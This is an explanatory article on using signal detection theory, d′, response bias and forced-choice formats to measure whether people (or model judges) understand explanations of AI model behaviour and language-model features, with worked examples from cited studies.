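# Judgment tasks for measuring whether people understand a model explanation

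## Sensitivity, bias and guessing in human judgments

A judgment task is an experiment in which a person examines one or more items and gives a short answer, such as yes or no, the left one or the right one, or the odd one out. Psychologists have used such tasks since the nineteenth century to measure how well people tell similar weights, sounds and tastes apart. Artificial intelligence researchers use them to find out whether people understand an explanation of what a model does. The *judge* is the person doing the task, and the *format* is what the judge is shown on each trial and what kind of answer they give. Psychologists call the theory of what the answers measure signal detection theory, after its early use in radar. Sensory scientists, who test things like whether people can taste a change in a recipe, speak of Thurstonian models.

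A model explanation is any text or picture meant to tell people why a model behaves as it does. One common kind is a sentence about a *feature*, a pattern of activity inside a language model that switches on only for some pieces of text. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives this example: "The token 'er' at the end of a comparative adjective describing size." A token is a word or part of one, so this feature should respond to the end of "bigger" and "taller". Another kind is the set of reasons a model gives for its own answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had language models answer short yes–no questions and collected either the step-by-step reasoning or a justification written afterwards.

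Understanding here means being able to tell what the model does from what it does not do. A judge who understands the sentence about "er" can separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. If the explanation is a model's stated reasons, a judge who understands them can predict its answer to a changed version of the question, which researchers call a simulation task. This notion of understanding is limited because it does not require the explanation to describe the real mechanism. Hong and Roth warn that stated reasons can help people predict a model even when they are a persuasive story told after the fact.

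Asking people to predict a model's answers is still a better test than asking them whether they understand. When Hong and Roth showed GPT-4's explanations to 28 people, their mean confidence in predicting its answers rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 100 questions for each of seven question types, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points (treating the answers as independent), so people may have learned nothing despite feeling much better informed. Explanations can also make predictions worse. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), where language models did the predicting, explanations from specially trained models helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

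### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a judge reads the sentence about "er", then sees texts one at a time and says whether each one fits. A yes to a text that switches the feature on is a *hit*, and a yes to any other text is a *false alarm*. The rates of misses and correct rejections add no information, since they are one minus the hit rate and one minus the false alarm rate.

Researchers who study the internals of models usually give this job to another language model, called a *model judge*. In *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, GPT-4o received an explanation, 10 passages where the feature fired strongly and 15 random ones, and returned a list of ones and zeroes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses much the same task, called "detection", and gives "male pronouns" as a sample description.

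The kind of error can show what is wrong with an explanation. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) points out that descriptions that are too narrow lead to misses, while those that are too broad include text that doesn't activate the feature. If the "er" feature also fires on "faster", a judge who relies on the words "describing size" will wrongly predict that it doesn't.

Measuring both misses and false alarms requires some texts that activate the feature and some that don't. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), researchers most often show human judges strongly activating examples and ask whether the description is correct and plausible. Without texts that leave the feature inactive, judges can't make false alarms, so the results can't show whether they recognize the feature or just tend to agree.

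The natural score for a mixed list is percent correct. On the list of 10 and 15, a judge that answers no every time scores 60%. Using equal numbers of both kinds fixes that problem, but percent correct can still hide differences in how willing judges are to say yes. Suppose judge A has 90% hits and 50% false alarms, while judge B has 70% hits and 30% false alarms. With equal numbers, both score 70%. But A said yes to 70% of the texts and B to only 50%, so their answers differ partly because A is more willing to say yes.

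### Two curves and a line

Signal detection theory assumes that, before answering, the judge forms an impression of how well each text fits, and it treats that impression as a single number. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* opens with the example of someone on a foggy street who combines footsteps, a vague outline and a trace of perfume into one sense of whether a person is coming. The number varies from occasion to occasion, even when the facts are the same.

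A judge's impressions of how well texts fit can be drawn as two bell curves of equal width on a horizontal axis that runs from "does not fit at all" to "fits perfectly". The left curve shows the impressions from texts that leave the feature off, and the right curve shows those from texts that switch it on. The curves overlap because some irrelevant texts look right and some genuine examples look odd. A vertical line across the axis marks the judge's threshold, and the judge says yes to everything to the right of it. The hit rate is the share of the right curve beyond the line, and the false alarm rate is the share of the left curve beyond it. Moving the line to the left raises both rates without changing the curves.

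*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At zero the curves coincide and the judge cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the line, measured from the point halfway between the peaks. A negative c means that the judge says yes on weak evidence, and a positive c means that the judge wants a lot of it. A tendency to prefer one answer whatever the evidence is a *response bias*. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

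d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.524, z(0.3) is −0.524 and z(0.9) is 1.28. In spreadsheets, the function is NORM.S.INV. For judge B, 30% of the left-hand curve lies beyond the line, so the line is 0.524 above the left peak. The line is also 0.524 below the right peak, because 70% of the right-hand curve lies beyond it. The distance between the peaks is the sum of these, so d′ is 1.05. The line is halfway between the peaks, so c is 0. For judge A, the same arithmetic gives a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.64. By this measure, A understood the explanation somewhat better but lost the advantage in percent correct by saying yes too easily.

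Landy works through an example in which 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60 give a d′ of 1.169. Papers can define the criterion, c, differently, so its values may not be comparable. Landy measures it from the left-hand peak and gets 0.385, whereas the midpoint formula gives −0.20 for the same judge.

The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual correction, which Landy credits to Hautus, adds half a trial to each of the four cells for every judge. It changes the d′ of 1.169 to 1.147, but it has a larger effect on short lists. A judge who gets all 10 matching and all 15 random passages right receives a d′ of about 3.55, a value determined entirely by the length of the list.

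### What moves the line

Landy names two main influences on the criterion: how common each kind of item is, and how bad each kind of mistake is. An airport baggage screener should say yes on slight evidence because a missed bomb is much worse than a needless search. When both mistakes are equally bad, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is the natural logarithm of the ratio of non-matching to matching items, divided by d′. For 15 random passages and 10 matching ones, the logarithm is 0.41, so a judge with a d′ of 1 should set c at 0.41, and a judge with a d′ of 0.5 should set it at 0.81. A judge with weaker evidence should therefore rely more on the base rate. People typically shift their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

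If the theory is right, these influences should change c but not d′. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models that judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. One version of the test swapped the order of the two answer options, and another added a sentence saying that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts were AI-generated.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift in people's c without a clear shift in their d′, and an explanation contributed to the shift. They analysed data from 290 participants, who looked at sets of 16 words and said whether a given theme was present. A control group worked alone, while other groups had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. Compared with the control group, it was 0.19 lower for people who saw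 a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who saw a recommendation with an explanation and uncertainty cues. People who could explore the evidence without any recommendation stayed close to the control group.

A study that reported only accuracy would have missed this shift in criterion, but "hidden bias" is perhaps a strong name for it. The explanation made participants less reluctant to say yes, but they still leaned towards no, because the criterion started at a very cautious 1.16 and fell by 0.34. Each participant also did only 20 trials, half of them training, so individual d′ estimates are very rough and the study could easily have failed to detect a modest difference in sensitivity.

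The same d′ formula can measure different things, depending on what the researcher counts as a hit. For Benk and Miller, a hit was noticing a theme that was present in the puzzle, so d′ measured how well people detected themes. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which counts only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, a hit is accepting the AI's advice when it is correct and a false alarm is accepting it when it is wrong. There, d′ measures how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice.

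### Thurstone's comparisons

So far the judge has seen one item at a time. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, models how people choose between two. People are inconsistent, so someone asked several times which of two handwriting specimens is better will not always give the same answer. Thurstone inferred that the impression a specimen makes varies from one comparison to the next, and that each specimen has its own bell curve of impressions. In each comparison, the judge picks the specimen that makes the stronger impression at the time.

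In the simplest version, the curves have equal spread and the fluctuations are independent, so the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one. If the better specimen wins a share p of the comparisons, the distance between the two specimens is √2 × z(p), measured in standard deviations of a single impression. A win rate of 76% puts them one standard deviation apart.

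Thurstone was interested in handwriting and children's drawings because their excellence cannot be measured directly. How well something fits an explanation cannot be measured directly either, so the method carries over. A *Thurstonian model* is any model in which each item produces a normally distributed impression and a *decision rule* turns the impressions into an answer. Thurstone was less sure about pooling the answers of many people, but considered it safe enough unless some prejudice about particular elements of the specimens splits the group. In an explanation study, differences in knowledge could split the group, for instance if half the judges do not know what a comparative adjective is.

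*A Transfer of Technology from Engineering* (Wichchukit and O'Mahony, 2010) describes why food scientists adopted d′: they needed a measure of the difference between two products that didn't depend on the test used. Food scientists had several test formats for finding out whether people could tell two products apart, and they reported whether the result was statistically significant. But significance depends on the number of tests as well as the size of the difference, and percentages of correct answers can't be compared across formats with different chance levels. Even the same judges with the same foods did better in some formats than in others.

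The *psychometric function* gives the probability of a correct answer in a particular format for each value of d′. When the judge picks which of two items has a named property, a format called two-alternative forced choice (2-AFC), the function is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a distance back into a proportion. Wichchukit and O'Mahony suggest using this function to interpret the scale: a d′ of 1 means 76% correct, 1.5 means 86%, 2 means 92% and 3 means 98%. In the duo–trio test, where the judge says which of two items matches a reference item, a d′ of 1 yields only 58%. To get d′ from a study's proportion of correct answers, one inverts the function for the format used.

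The aim is independence from the test, which holds only if the model describes the judge's decision rule correctly and the format does not change the judge's impressions. Tasters forget the first sample while they try the third, and a judge keeping four long passages in mind may well have the same trouble.

### Knowing or guessing

There is a simpler account, and many people use it without noticing. Judges either know the answer or guess. If g is the *guessing level*, the share of correct answers expected from a judge with no sensitivity, then

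p(correct) = g + (1 − g) · p(discriminate)

and, turned round,

p(discriminate) = [p(correct) − g] / (1 − g)

The formula converts a score of 70% in 2-AFC, where g is 1/2, to 40%, meaning that the judge knew the answer in four trials out of ten and guessed in the rest. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, uses this formula as one way to express a difference, but says it is almost always unreasonable to assume that some people always discriminate and the others always guess.

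Correcting for guessing can give different results for the same judge when the task format changes. 2-AFC and duo–trio both have a guessing level of 1/2, so the same correction applies to both. But a judge with a d′ of 1 is expected to score 76% in 2-AFC and 58% in duo–trio on the same items, which the correction converts to 52% and 16% of answers known. No adjustment for chance can reconcile these figures, because the guessing level is the same in both formats.

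Results below the guessing level are also hard to handle. In Hong and Roth's study, one type of changed question reversed something the original had taken for granted, for example by asking about a president instead of a king. Without an explanation, people predicted the model's answer correctly only 36% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. Following a mistaken rule could produce such a score. On other questions, some participants assumed that the model would repeat its first answer, and they may have done the same here. Christensen's software sets d′ to zero for any score below the guessing level. That makes sense for a yoghurt tasting test, but in a study of explanations it would hide evidence that people were systematically wrong.

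There is more than one guessing model for yes–no answers. Subtracting the false alarm rate (F) from the hit rate (H) gives 40% for both judge A and judge B, the same tie as percent correct. If instead a judge who does not know says yes at the false alarm rate, the share known is (H − F)/(1 − F), which is 80% for A and 57% for B. So percent correct also depends on a theory of how judges answer. Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* that, in memory research, percent correct and H − F both rest on the assumption that items fall into a few discrete states, known or not known.

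They criticize d′ nearly as strongly. In their simulated experiments, pairs of conditions with equal sensitivity and different bias produced false differences in d′ too often. The same happened with A′, a measure that *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses in a proposal for judging the explanations of recommender systems. The problem with d′ is that it assumes both bell curves have the same width. Judges A and B show how much this assumption matters. If the impressions from matching texts vary only 0.69 times as much as those from the others, both judges have exactly the same pair of curves and differ only in where they put the line. Such a difference in variation is plausible because the 10 passages that activate a feature most will often resemble each other, while 15 random ones will not.

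A single hit rate and false alarm rate cannot show which picture is right. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* calls the underlying distributions unknowable for this kind of task. Levi and colleagues recommend d_a, a relative of d′ that allows the distributions to have different widths. Calculating it requires several pairs of hit and false alarm rates, which can be obtained from confidence ratings and plotted as an ROC curve. The alternative is to use a task format in which the judge doesn't have to set a cutoff between responses.

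### The formats

Christensen considers yes–no and same–different judgments open to response bias, but not the forced-choice, duo–trio and triangle formats, because consistently favouring one answer in those formats leads to more errors. Landy, however, notes that people who see two items in sequence often favour one position. A simulation task can take several of these forms, most often yes–no.

| Format | What the judge sees | What the judge answers | Guessing level |
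|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no | The explanation and one item | Does the item fit? | 1/2 with equal numbers of both kinds; otherwise it depends on bias |
| Same–different | Two items | Are they the same kind or different? | 1/2 with equal numbers of same and different pairs; otherwise it depends on bias |
| 2-AFC | The explanation and two items, one of which fits | Which one fits? | 1/2 |
| m-AFC | The explanation and m items, one of which fits | Which one fits? | 1/m |
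| Duo–trio test | A reference item and two others | Which one matches the reference? | 1/2 |
| Triangle test, or intruder detection | Three items, two of them alike | Which one is different? | 1/3 |
| Tetrad test | Four items, two of each kind | Which items belong together? | 1/3 |
| Rating | The explanation, with or without items | A number on a scale | None, because no answer is correct |

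## Writing trials that test understanding of an explanation

Before choosing a format, a researcher has to decide what the judge must get right. Most studies of explanations use one of four tasks: predicting the model's output, finding a change that would alter it, predicting whether a feature fires, or spotting the model's mistakes. In all four, the researcher runs the model to get the *answer key*, the list of correct answers.

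Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed the first two tasks in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They complained that researchers mostly relied on knowing a good explanation when they saw one. They argued that experts should ideally test an explanation by using it in their real work, as a doctor would when making a diagnosis. Since that is expensive, they suggested simpler tasks that keep the essence of the real one and that lay people can do.

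### Predicting the output

In *forward simulation*, the judge sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the judge should predict this output even when it is wrong, so if the model calls a husky a wolf, the correct answer is "wolf".

People tend to expect a model to see what they see. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people begin by projecting their own beliefs onto the AI and revise them when an explanation differs from the one they would have given. If a model labels 85% of a set of photographs correctly, a judge who ignores the explanation and names every object correctly will predict 85% of the model's labels.

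To keep judges from scoring well by simply naming the real object, Yang and colleagues used 89 images, of which the model had misclassified 59. Judges chose between the true label and one other, so always picking the true label would score only 34%. But a judge who noticed that the model was usually wrong could score 66% by always picking the false label. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications, either strategy would score 50%.

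Researchers also have to decide whether to show explanations during the test trials. In a husky-or-wolf experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people studied five images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its output for seven new images without any explanation. This tests whether they learned something general about the model. Showing an explanation with each test image tests whether they can apply it, but the explanation may give the answer away. For example, someone who reads "a wolf's muzzle" can guess that the model predicted "wolf" without understanding the model.

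Forward simulation can't show whether the judge knows which part of the input mattered. A judge may notice that the model says "wolf" whenever there is snow, and predict its answers well, without knowing whether it responds to the snow or to the pine trees that usually come with it. To test this, a trial has to change the picture so that the snow or the trees appear alone.

### Changing the input

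In *counterfactual simulation*, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, the judge sees an explanation, an input and the model's output, and says what would have to change to get a different output. For example, the judge might suggest replacing the snow in the input with grass. The researcher then makes the change and runs the model again.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) introduced a common variant in which the researcher changes the input and the judge predicts the new output. The change can be a new question about the same text, as in the model-judge experiments in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026).

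A judge who guesses between two equally common outputs will be right half the time. If the judge instead has to edit the input to change the output, the success rate from guessing depends on how easily the model changes its answer, so the researcher has to measure it by trying random edits. Judges can also succeed by making very large edits, such as raising a wine's alcohol content to the maximum, which may change the model's verdict even if the judge has no idea where the boundary lies. The trial should therefore limit the size of the edit or account for it in the score.

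### Rules against weights

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, used both tasks to compare two common kinds of explanation. They trained small neural networks to sort wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, using six attributes for each. Some of the 340 participants saw a decision tree ("rules"), with tests such as whether the alcohol content is above 11. Others saw a number to multiply each attribute by before adding up the results ("weights"), and a third group saw one or the other at random. Everyone did 40 forward trials, then 40 counterfactual trials in which they changed one attribute to flip the network's output. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

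The explanations agreed with the network on 90% of the items, so a person who followed them perfectly would score about 90% on the forward task, compared with 50% for guessing.

People in the rules group correctly predicted the network's output for 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines when they could see the tree, and for 63.9% of each when it was hidden. For mushrooms, d′ fell from about 1.6 to 0.7, assuming that people favoured neither output. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, perhaps because people only needed to remember the direction in which each attribute pushed the output.

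Neither kind of explanation was better overall. People did better with rules than with weights on mushrooms when the explanation was visible (78.7% to 65.6%), but better with weights than with rules on wine when it was hidden (72.3% to 63.9%). The second result would not have appeared if the explanation had stayed on the screen in every trial. But the hidden trials don't show how people would do with no explanation, because the same people had seen it in other trials.

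In the counterfactual task, people with weights changed the network's prediction for wine 43.6% of the time, against 26.8% for people with rules, but the two groups did not differ significantly on mushrooms. Rawshan and colleagues conclude that counterfactual tasks are harder than forward ones. This is plausible, since some of the 24 students they interviewed repeated whatever change they had made before. But the percentages don't show how much harder they are, because guessing succeeds 50% of the time in the forward task and at an unknown rate in the counterfactual one. The counterfactual trials also always came second, so people had more practice but were probably more tired.

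Some of the failures may not have been the judges' fault. When Rawshan and colleagues simulated their participants with a computer model of human reasoning, edits that went further past the explanation's boundary succeeded more often. They take this as a sign that the explanations' boundary differed from the network's. People with rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past a threshold they remembered, so a judge who understood the tree perfectly could still fail. A simple remedy is to score each edit against both the network and the explanation. If an edit flips the tree's answer but not the network's, that suggests the explanation is bad. If it flips neither, that suggests the judge misread the explanation.

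The results also apply only to people who could read the diagrams, because another 300 people failed the comprehension questions and did not take part.

### Predicting when a feature fires

If the explanation describes a feature, as in the "er" example, the judge predicts whether a text activates that feature. The answer key is a record of the feature's activity on each text.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) define two judgment tasks in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In *detection*, the judge reads a passage and says whether the feature fires anywhere in it. One of their explanations describes words of movement or change, often a return or reversal, so a judge should accept "were forced to retreat" and reject "frozen pizzas, snacks". In *fuzzing*, the judge reads a passage with some words marked and says whether the explanation describes those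 words.

Comparing fuzzing and detection scores can reveal what is missing from an explanation. Suppose a feature fires on "return" only in passages about tax, but the explanation is just "the word 'return'". The explanation will do well in fuzzing, because the marked word in the activating passages is always "return", but in detection it will cause false alarms on passages about returning library books. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations which get the words right but not the context can score high on fuzzing and lower on detection.

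The texts that don't activate the feature determine how hard the task is. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for features, uses ten random passages and four that activate the feature, so answering no every time gives 71% accuracy. Random passages are also easy to reject, since few of them resemble what the explanation describes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 harder passages per feature, which activate a similar feature but not the one being explained. These test whether an explanation is specific enough to distinguish a feature from similar ones.

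The layout of a trial can also reveal the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing trials stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature explanations. The site's software had cut most activating passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle word. As a result, the middle word was almost always marked in activating passages and almost never in the others. Answering yes whenever the middle word is marked, without reading the explanation, is correct 97.9% of the time when both kinds of passage count equally. The model judges that read the explanations scored 83.8%. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule based only on the number of marked words did nearly as well (96.9%).

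The model judges don't seem to have used the shortcut, because they rarely followed it in the few trials where it pointed to the wrong answer. But people who do dozens of these trials might well notice the pattern. Cutting passages at random positions and placing marks the same way in both kinds of passage would remove it.

A perfect score on these trials would show only that the judge knows when the feature activates. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6. For a feature like this, it makes more sense to show judges text the model wrote with the feature turned up and ask what changed.

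### Spotting the model's mistakes

People often want an explanation so they can tell when to distrust a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim list finding errors as one of the real uses for which researchers should test explanations. Finding errors can be turned into a simple yes–no task.

In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) showed 139 participants photographs, each with its true label and an explanation of the model's classification. Participants did not see the classification itself and had to say whether it was correct. Five of the six explanation methods produced heat maps of the parts of the image that influenced the classification. The sixth gave only the model's confidence in its top three answers. Each participant judged four images per method, two classified correctly and two incorrectly.

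In the table below, a hit is when a participant says the model was correct and it was, and a false alarm is when a participant says the model was correct but it was wrong. d′ and c are calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 35.6% | 1.05 | −0.16 |
| GradCAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 57.9% | 0.59 | −0.49 |
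| LRP | 58.3% | 74.8% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 21.9% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 54.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 49.6% | 0.16 | −0.07 |

Labarta and colleagues conclude that GradCAM was among the best methods for helping people trust the AI's decisions, and that SHAP was by far the best for helping people question them. These results mostly reflect response bias. In 72% of trials, people who saw SHAP's heat maps said the model was wrong, so they caught most of its errors but also rejected two thirds of its correct answers. GradCAM's heat maps had the opposite effect, perhaps because they look more convincing. The two methods differ much more in response bias (c) than in sensitivity (d′), and neither helped people much in judging when the model was right.

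Confidence scores did best even though they include no reasons. Spotting errors therefore tests whether people know when to rely on a model, which they can know without understanding how it works.

A judge can also understand an explanation and still give the wrong answer. Labarta and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly labelled a picture of a horse because of a photographer's tag in the corner. A judge who sees a heat map highlighting the tag may reasonably conclude that the model got the picture wrong. This answer will be scored as an error, even though the judge understood what the model was doing. A second question, about whether the model used a sensible part of the image, would let the judge show this understanding.

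### One question in four formats

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a feature responds to legal language. Judges can't answer that directly, because they can't see the feature. But they can read the explanation "legal language, as in contracts and statutes" and predict what the feature will do with particular texts, such as these:

- A: "The tenant shall indemnify the landlord against all claims."
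- B: "Notwithstanding clause 4, either party may terminate this agreement."
- C: "The lawyer ate her lunch on the steps of the court."

If the recordings show that the feature fires on A and B but not on C, the researcher can write the following trials.

| Format | Texts shown | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes–no | C | Does the feature fire on this text? | No |
| 2-AFC | A and C | On which text does it fire? | A |
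| Odd-one-out | A, B and C | Which text differs from the other two? | C |
| Rating | A | How strongly does it fire: not at all, weakly or strongly? | Whatever the recording shows |

The yes–no trial gives the judge the least help. Text C is about the law but isn't written in legal language, and the judge has to decide alone whether that is close enough. A wrong answer may therefore come from a lenient criterion rather than a misunderstanding.

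In the 2-AFC trial, the judge knows that exactly one text activates the feature and only has to decide which fits better. The judge doesn't have to decide how close a fit is close enough, but can work by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier image experiment in which judges saw pictures that activated a unit strongly, pictures that barely activated it, and two new pictures to choose between. The weak examples made it clear that the unit didn't detect corn, so judges could pick the right picture without knowing what the unit did detect. With texts, the researcher can make elimination harder by choosing a wrong option on the same subject as the right one, such as text C.

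The odd-one-out trial reveals more of the answer, because texts A and B show the judge what the activating texts have in common. Someone could choose C without reading the explanation. The format is therefore better suited to testing whether a feature's examples belong together than to testing whether an explanation of them is good. It also doesn't specify how the texts should differ, so someone might pick B because it is the only one with a number in it.

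A rating can carry more information than a yes or no, but the judge needs to know what "weakly" and "strongly" mean. In the user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), people first looked at five images that strongly activated a feature, with scores for each part of the image, and then rated other images as low, medium or high. This took them 25 minutes on average for only two features. Their ratings could be checked against correct answers, whereas a rating from 1 to 4 of how well "legal language" describes a feature is an opinion with no correct answer.

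### Is prediction the same as understanding?

According to *Evaluating Explainable AI*, a person's ability to predict a model's behaviour indicates that they understand why it gives its outputs. Yang and colleagues go further and define understanding as a match between what the AI does with its inputs and what the person thinks it does.

People may predict a model well for reasons unrelated to understanding it, such as sharing its opinions or having learned a rule of thumb. In the wine experiment, the rules and weights came from simpler models fitted to imitate the network, so even someone who had memorized them would know nothing about how the network itself worked. People can also understand an explanation and still predict badly. One student whom Rawshan and colleagues interviewed knew how to use the weights but found the arithmetic too hard when the total was close to zero.

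Changing the inputs partly answers this objection, because shared opinions and rules of thumb tend to fail on unusual cases. A judge who can predict the model's behaviour on those cases probably knows something about what drives it. But to support a claim that people understand the mechanism, a study has to test them on it, for example by asking what the model will do when the researcher switches a feature off.

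Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a decision, which avoids the question of what understanding is. They regard predicting the model's output as a proxy only weakly linked to the purposes explanations serve. To measure this improvement, the researcher has to specify the possible actions, the possible states of the world and how good each action is in each state.

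Guo and colleagues' main example is a doctor who must decide whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. If 40% of patients have the disease and the doctor knows nothing else, the best policy is never to order a biopsy, which averages 0.5. A doctor who could always tell who was ill would average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. So an explanation could raise the average score of a doctor who already followed the best policy by at most 0.2. Using real patient records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated the possible gain at about 0.12.

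Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation can't improve the decisions of a perfectly rational person who already has the model's input and its prediction. The software computes the explanation from those two things, so it adds no information about the patient. Explanations can help real people only because people don't extract all the information from the data themselves. Guo and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring how well people decide without the explanation, to see how much room there is for improvement.

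This approach has been applied to two older experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They did poorly on their own, and heat maps of the important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added little to what they had already worked out, and the effects ranged from −2 to +1 points.

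But an explanation can improve decisions without improving anyone's understanding of the model. In the hotel experiment, heat maps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points. These were *sham explanations*, which look like explanations but carry no information about the model. The confidence intervals for the real and random heat maps overlap (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10), so most of the benefit may have come from something other than what the heat maps showed.

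The decision-theoretic approach is therefore better at showing whether an explanation is useful than whether people understood it. It is the right choice when there is a particular decision to improve, such as whether to order a biopsy. It is harder to apply to a public collection of feature explanations, which people will use for purposes nobody has foreseen. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the worst case over a class of possible decisions, but that gives a value for the information in the explanation and does not show whether a reader can use it. Testing whether readers can use it still requires asking them what the feature will do.

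## Yes–no and same–different judgments with confidence ratings

In a yes–no or same–different trial, judges decide for themselves how much evidence they need to answer "yes" or "different". Researchers therefore have to count misses and false alarms separately, and they can learn much more by also asking judges how confident they are.

### From counts to d′ and c

For example, a judge might be given the explanation "legal language, as in contracts and statutes" and 40 texts. Twenty activate the feature, and the other 20 mention courts or lawyers but don't activate it. If the judge says yes to 16 of the activating texts and 5 of the others, the hit rate is 0.80 and the false alarm rate is 0.25, with z values of 0.842 and −0.674. So d′ is 0.842 + 0.674 = 1.52, and c is −½(0.842 − 0.674) = −0.08, which means the judge has almost no bias.

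A more cautious judge says yes to 14 activating texts and to none of the others, so the researcher needs the half-trial correction. This adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total. The hit rate is then 14.5/21 = 0.690 and the false alarm rate is 0.5/21 = 0.024, which give a d′ of 2.48 and a c of 0.74. The same correction lowers the first judge's d′ from 1.52 to 1.43.

If the cautious judge had seen 80 texts, again with 70% hits and no false alarms, d′ would be 2.76. With harder texts, on which the judge made some false alarms, d′ would depend less on the number of texts.

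Pooling the answers of several judges causes a different problem, because it can lower d′ when the judges have different criteria. If two judges both have a d′ of 2, but one has a criterion of 1 and the other a criterion of −1, their hit rates are 50% and 98%, and their false alarm rates are 2% and 50%. The average rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. It is better to calculate d′ for each judge and then average the results, provided each judge has done enough trials.

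With few trials per judge, a probit regression works better. It predicts the z value of the probability of a yes from the kind of text, and the coefficient for the kind of text is d′. The researcher can let the criterion differ between judges by giving each a separate intercept. In the manual for the sensR software, *Thurstonian Models for Sensory Discrimination*, Christensen and Brockhoff (2023) use a simple version of this regression for the yes–no format, which sensory scientists call "A–not A".

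### Better discrimination or a different threshold?

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) shows why d′ and c are worth calculating. Analysts learned to spot AI-generated images from a set of 50 AI-generated pictures and only 7 real ones, an imbalance that could have simply taught them to answer "AI" more often. Their d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003), while c fell by 0.12, a change that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). A small change in bias remains possible, but it can't account for the rise in d′.

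Benk and Miller found the opposite pattern with word puzzles, a lower criterion with no reliable difference in accuracy or d′. The criterion dropped by 0.34 among people who saw a recommendation with an explanation, but the explanation and its uncertainty cues account for at most 0.15 of that, because a recommendation alone produced much of the drop.

The shift also grew during the session. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their criterion between the ten training trials and the ten test trials. The control group and the people who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not. The people who explored the evidence improved their d′ the most, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw a recommendation without an explanation.

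Benk and Miller found that knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c, which suggests that experts and novices had similar criteria on average. They conclude that a recommendation shifts experts' criteria as much as novices', but this doesn't follow without comparing the size of the shift in each group.

Explanations may also make judges more reluctant to accept an answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) considers language models that accept or reject a recommendation after reading a record of the steps behind it, and counts the rejection of a flawed recommendation as a hit. It predicts that longer records will move the criterion towards rejection, because each additional step gives the model another possible reason to reject. False alarms on correct recommendations would then rise even if d′ stayed the same. Labelling each excerpt of the record with the option it describes should reduce this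 shift, which comes partly from uncertainty about what an excerpt refers to.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, extend this kind of analysis to people who check AI outputs for unfairness. They point out that the researcher must first choose a standard of fairness, which determines which answers count as hits or false alarms. The same answers can give a different d′ under a different standard. Feature explanations raise a similar difficulty when a feature fires weakly on a text, because the correct answer then depends on how much activity the researcher counts as firing.

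### Several criteria from one session

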